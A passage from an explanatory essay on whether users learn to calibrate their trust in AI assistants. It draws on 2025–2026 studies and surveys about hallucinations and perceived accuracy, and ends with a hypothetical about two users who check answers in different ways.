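Other experiments also give little reason to think that practice is enough. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026), computer science students thought a text-sorting system became more accurate over successive rounds, although it had not. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) found that trust fell over 15 trials, but the researchers could not establish whether it moved closer to what the system deserved. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), people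 who had used AI on simple tasks were less likely to realize that working alone was faster, though judging time saved may be a different skill from spotting wrong answers.

Surveys can reach regular users, but they mostly measure self-reported trust. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, in the winter of 2024–25. About two-thirds of those who used AI assistants had noticed hallucinations. Asked how hallucinations affected their trust, 49% reported no change, 20% a slight loss and 31% a significant loss. Some of those who reported a significant loss apparently lost trust during the survey, when they saw an example of a hallucination.

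None of these answers alone shows whether someone's trust is well calibrated. Someone who already expected occasional mistakes has no reason to lose trust after seeing one. About 11% of respondents described adjusting their trust to the situation, and one wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%". That may be a sensible rule for when to check, but it doesn't show that this person can tell which answers are wrong.

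Knowing how assistants work may matter more than using them often. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025) surveyed university students and found that those with less technical understanding trusted ChatGPT more. It didn't test whether the more knowledgeable students were better at recognizing wrong answers. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have followed ordinary users for months and measured whether they got better at this, so there is very little evidence on long-term learning.

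Experience with a chatbot can also mislead people. Magnus warned that a chatbot's success on one topic is a poor guide to the next, but people form beliefs about a language model's abilities much as they do about a person's, according to MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people*. They might reasonably expect a friend who is picky about correcting grammar to write good sentences too.

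Wikipedia's readers had the advantage of seeing the same pages. When the false claims about Seigenthaler were exposed, millions of people who had never read his biography learned that a little-read article could contain a serious falsehood. An AI assistant's mistakes sometimes make the news too, but most occur in private conversations, so a user who repeats a wrong founding year may never learn that it was wrong.

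Users who check only the answers they doubt also misjudge how often the assistant is wrong. Ana confirms that it is bad at obscure questions, but she never finds its errors on well-documented ones. Ben catches fewer errors, but because he checks all kinds of answers, his results correctly suggest that the assistant is wrong about 10% of the time. If Ana occasionally checked an answer she trusted, she would be more likely to notice when her rule stopped working.
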